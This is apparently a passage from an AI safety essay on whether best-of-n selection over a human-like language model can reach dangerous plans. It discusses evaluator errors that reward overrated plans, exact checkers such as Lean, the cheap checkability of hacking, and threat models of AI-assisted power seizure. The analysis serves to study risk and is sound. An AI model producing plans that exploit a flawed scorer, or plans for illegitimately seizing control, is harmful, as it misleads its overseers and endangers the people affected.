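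That is good evidence that selection among plans can work, but it is less reassuring about errors in the tail. If the scorer is the same model that wrote the plans, or a close relative, the two are likely to share the same errors, so a second check by the same scorer removes few of the mistakes that the first one missed. A better evaluator allows more selection before it starts to hurt. In the example above, cutting the share of flawed plans from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 makes best-of-10,000 useful again, with a flawed plan winning only about 10% of the time. But a user who doesn't know the rate of flaws can't tell how much selection is too much.

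In some domains, a program can check answers exactly. A program called Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof written in its code, and AI models have written new proofs that pass. When such a check passes practically no false proofs, a user can draw a million attempts and trust the one that passes. Drawing more attempts takes more computation but adds almost no risk of accepting a bad one. The check covers the theorem as stated in the code, so someone still has to confirm that it is the theorem people meant.

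Results like these show that selection can take AI beyond what people have found, which counts against the prediction in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that language models won't get far beyond human-written material. They don't show that imitating humans is enough, because companies first train such models on internet text and then, as Dharna and colleagues describe, teach them mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning. A reader commented on the essay that reinforcement learning has become a growing part of training, so claims about where the abilities come from go out of date quickly. The mathematical models resemble AlphaGo after it had learned from its own games more than its policy network.

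Exact checks also exist in some areas that matter for gaining power. An attempt to break into a copy of a computer system either works or fails, and an attacker can try thousands of times in private. Selection should therefore become strong in hacking well before it does in politics, where nobody can run such trials. An ambitious plan made up mostly of checkable steps is more like Go than one that depends on persuading an army.

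### Which conclusions survive

Low probability under a human-like model still does not make an option unreachable. Finding a kind of plan with probability 0.0001 by brute force costs a few hundred dollars, and it may cost little more when the plan needs several rare steps that a scorer can judge one by one. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because it would hardly ever suggest something has to say how many times people will ask and what will choose among the answers.

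Selection finds the effective options only if the evaluator is accurate for rare, extreme options. Such evaluators exist for Go, mathematics and parts of programming. For most open-ended plans, heavy selection today would more often find a plan that the evaluator overrates than a brilliant one. An overrated plan can also be dangerous, especially if someone acts on it because of its high score.

Move 37 is not enough to support the claim about seizures of power, and other arguments for that claim start from different distributions. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* considers a plan drawn at random from all writable plans that would achieve some superhuman technological goal, and concludes that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. By contrast, most plans drawn from a human-like model would leave other people alive and in charge, as most human plans do. *Parametrically Retargetable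 Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses, but with a base distribution that treats all outcomes as equally likely, so its results for them don't carry over directly to a base of human behaviour.

Starting from human behaviour helps, then, but selection erodes that advantage. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that models mostly behave nicely because most behaviour in human writing is nice, and that training on competence alone will favour whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating. Best-of-n with a scorer that ignores harm has the same tendency, though the number of draws limits it. Suppose one in a billion answers to ordinary business questions were a workable plan for taking control of something illegitimately. At a million questions a day, one such answer would appear about every three years without selection. With best-of-10,000 and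 a scorer that favoured such plans, the selected answers could include up to ten a day.

The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Selection can also make such plans rarer than they were in the original model, if the scorer reliably marks them down. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more broadly that people don't need to build AI whose long-term goals they would be happy to see optimised extremely hard. AlphaGo had to search as hard as it could because it was trying to beat Lee Sedol. Someone choosing among business plans can stop at a hundred draws, and if the scorer has flaws like those in the example, the plans stop getting better at about that point anyway.
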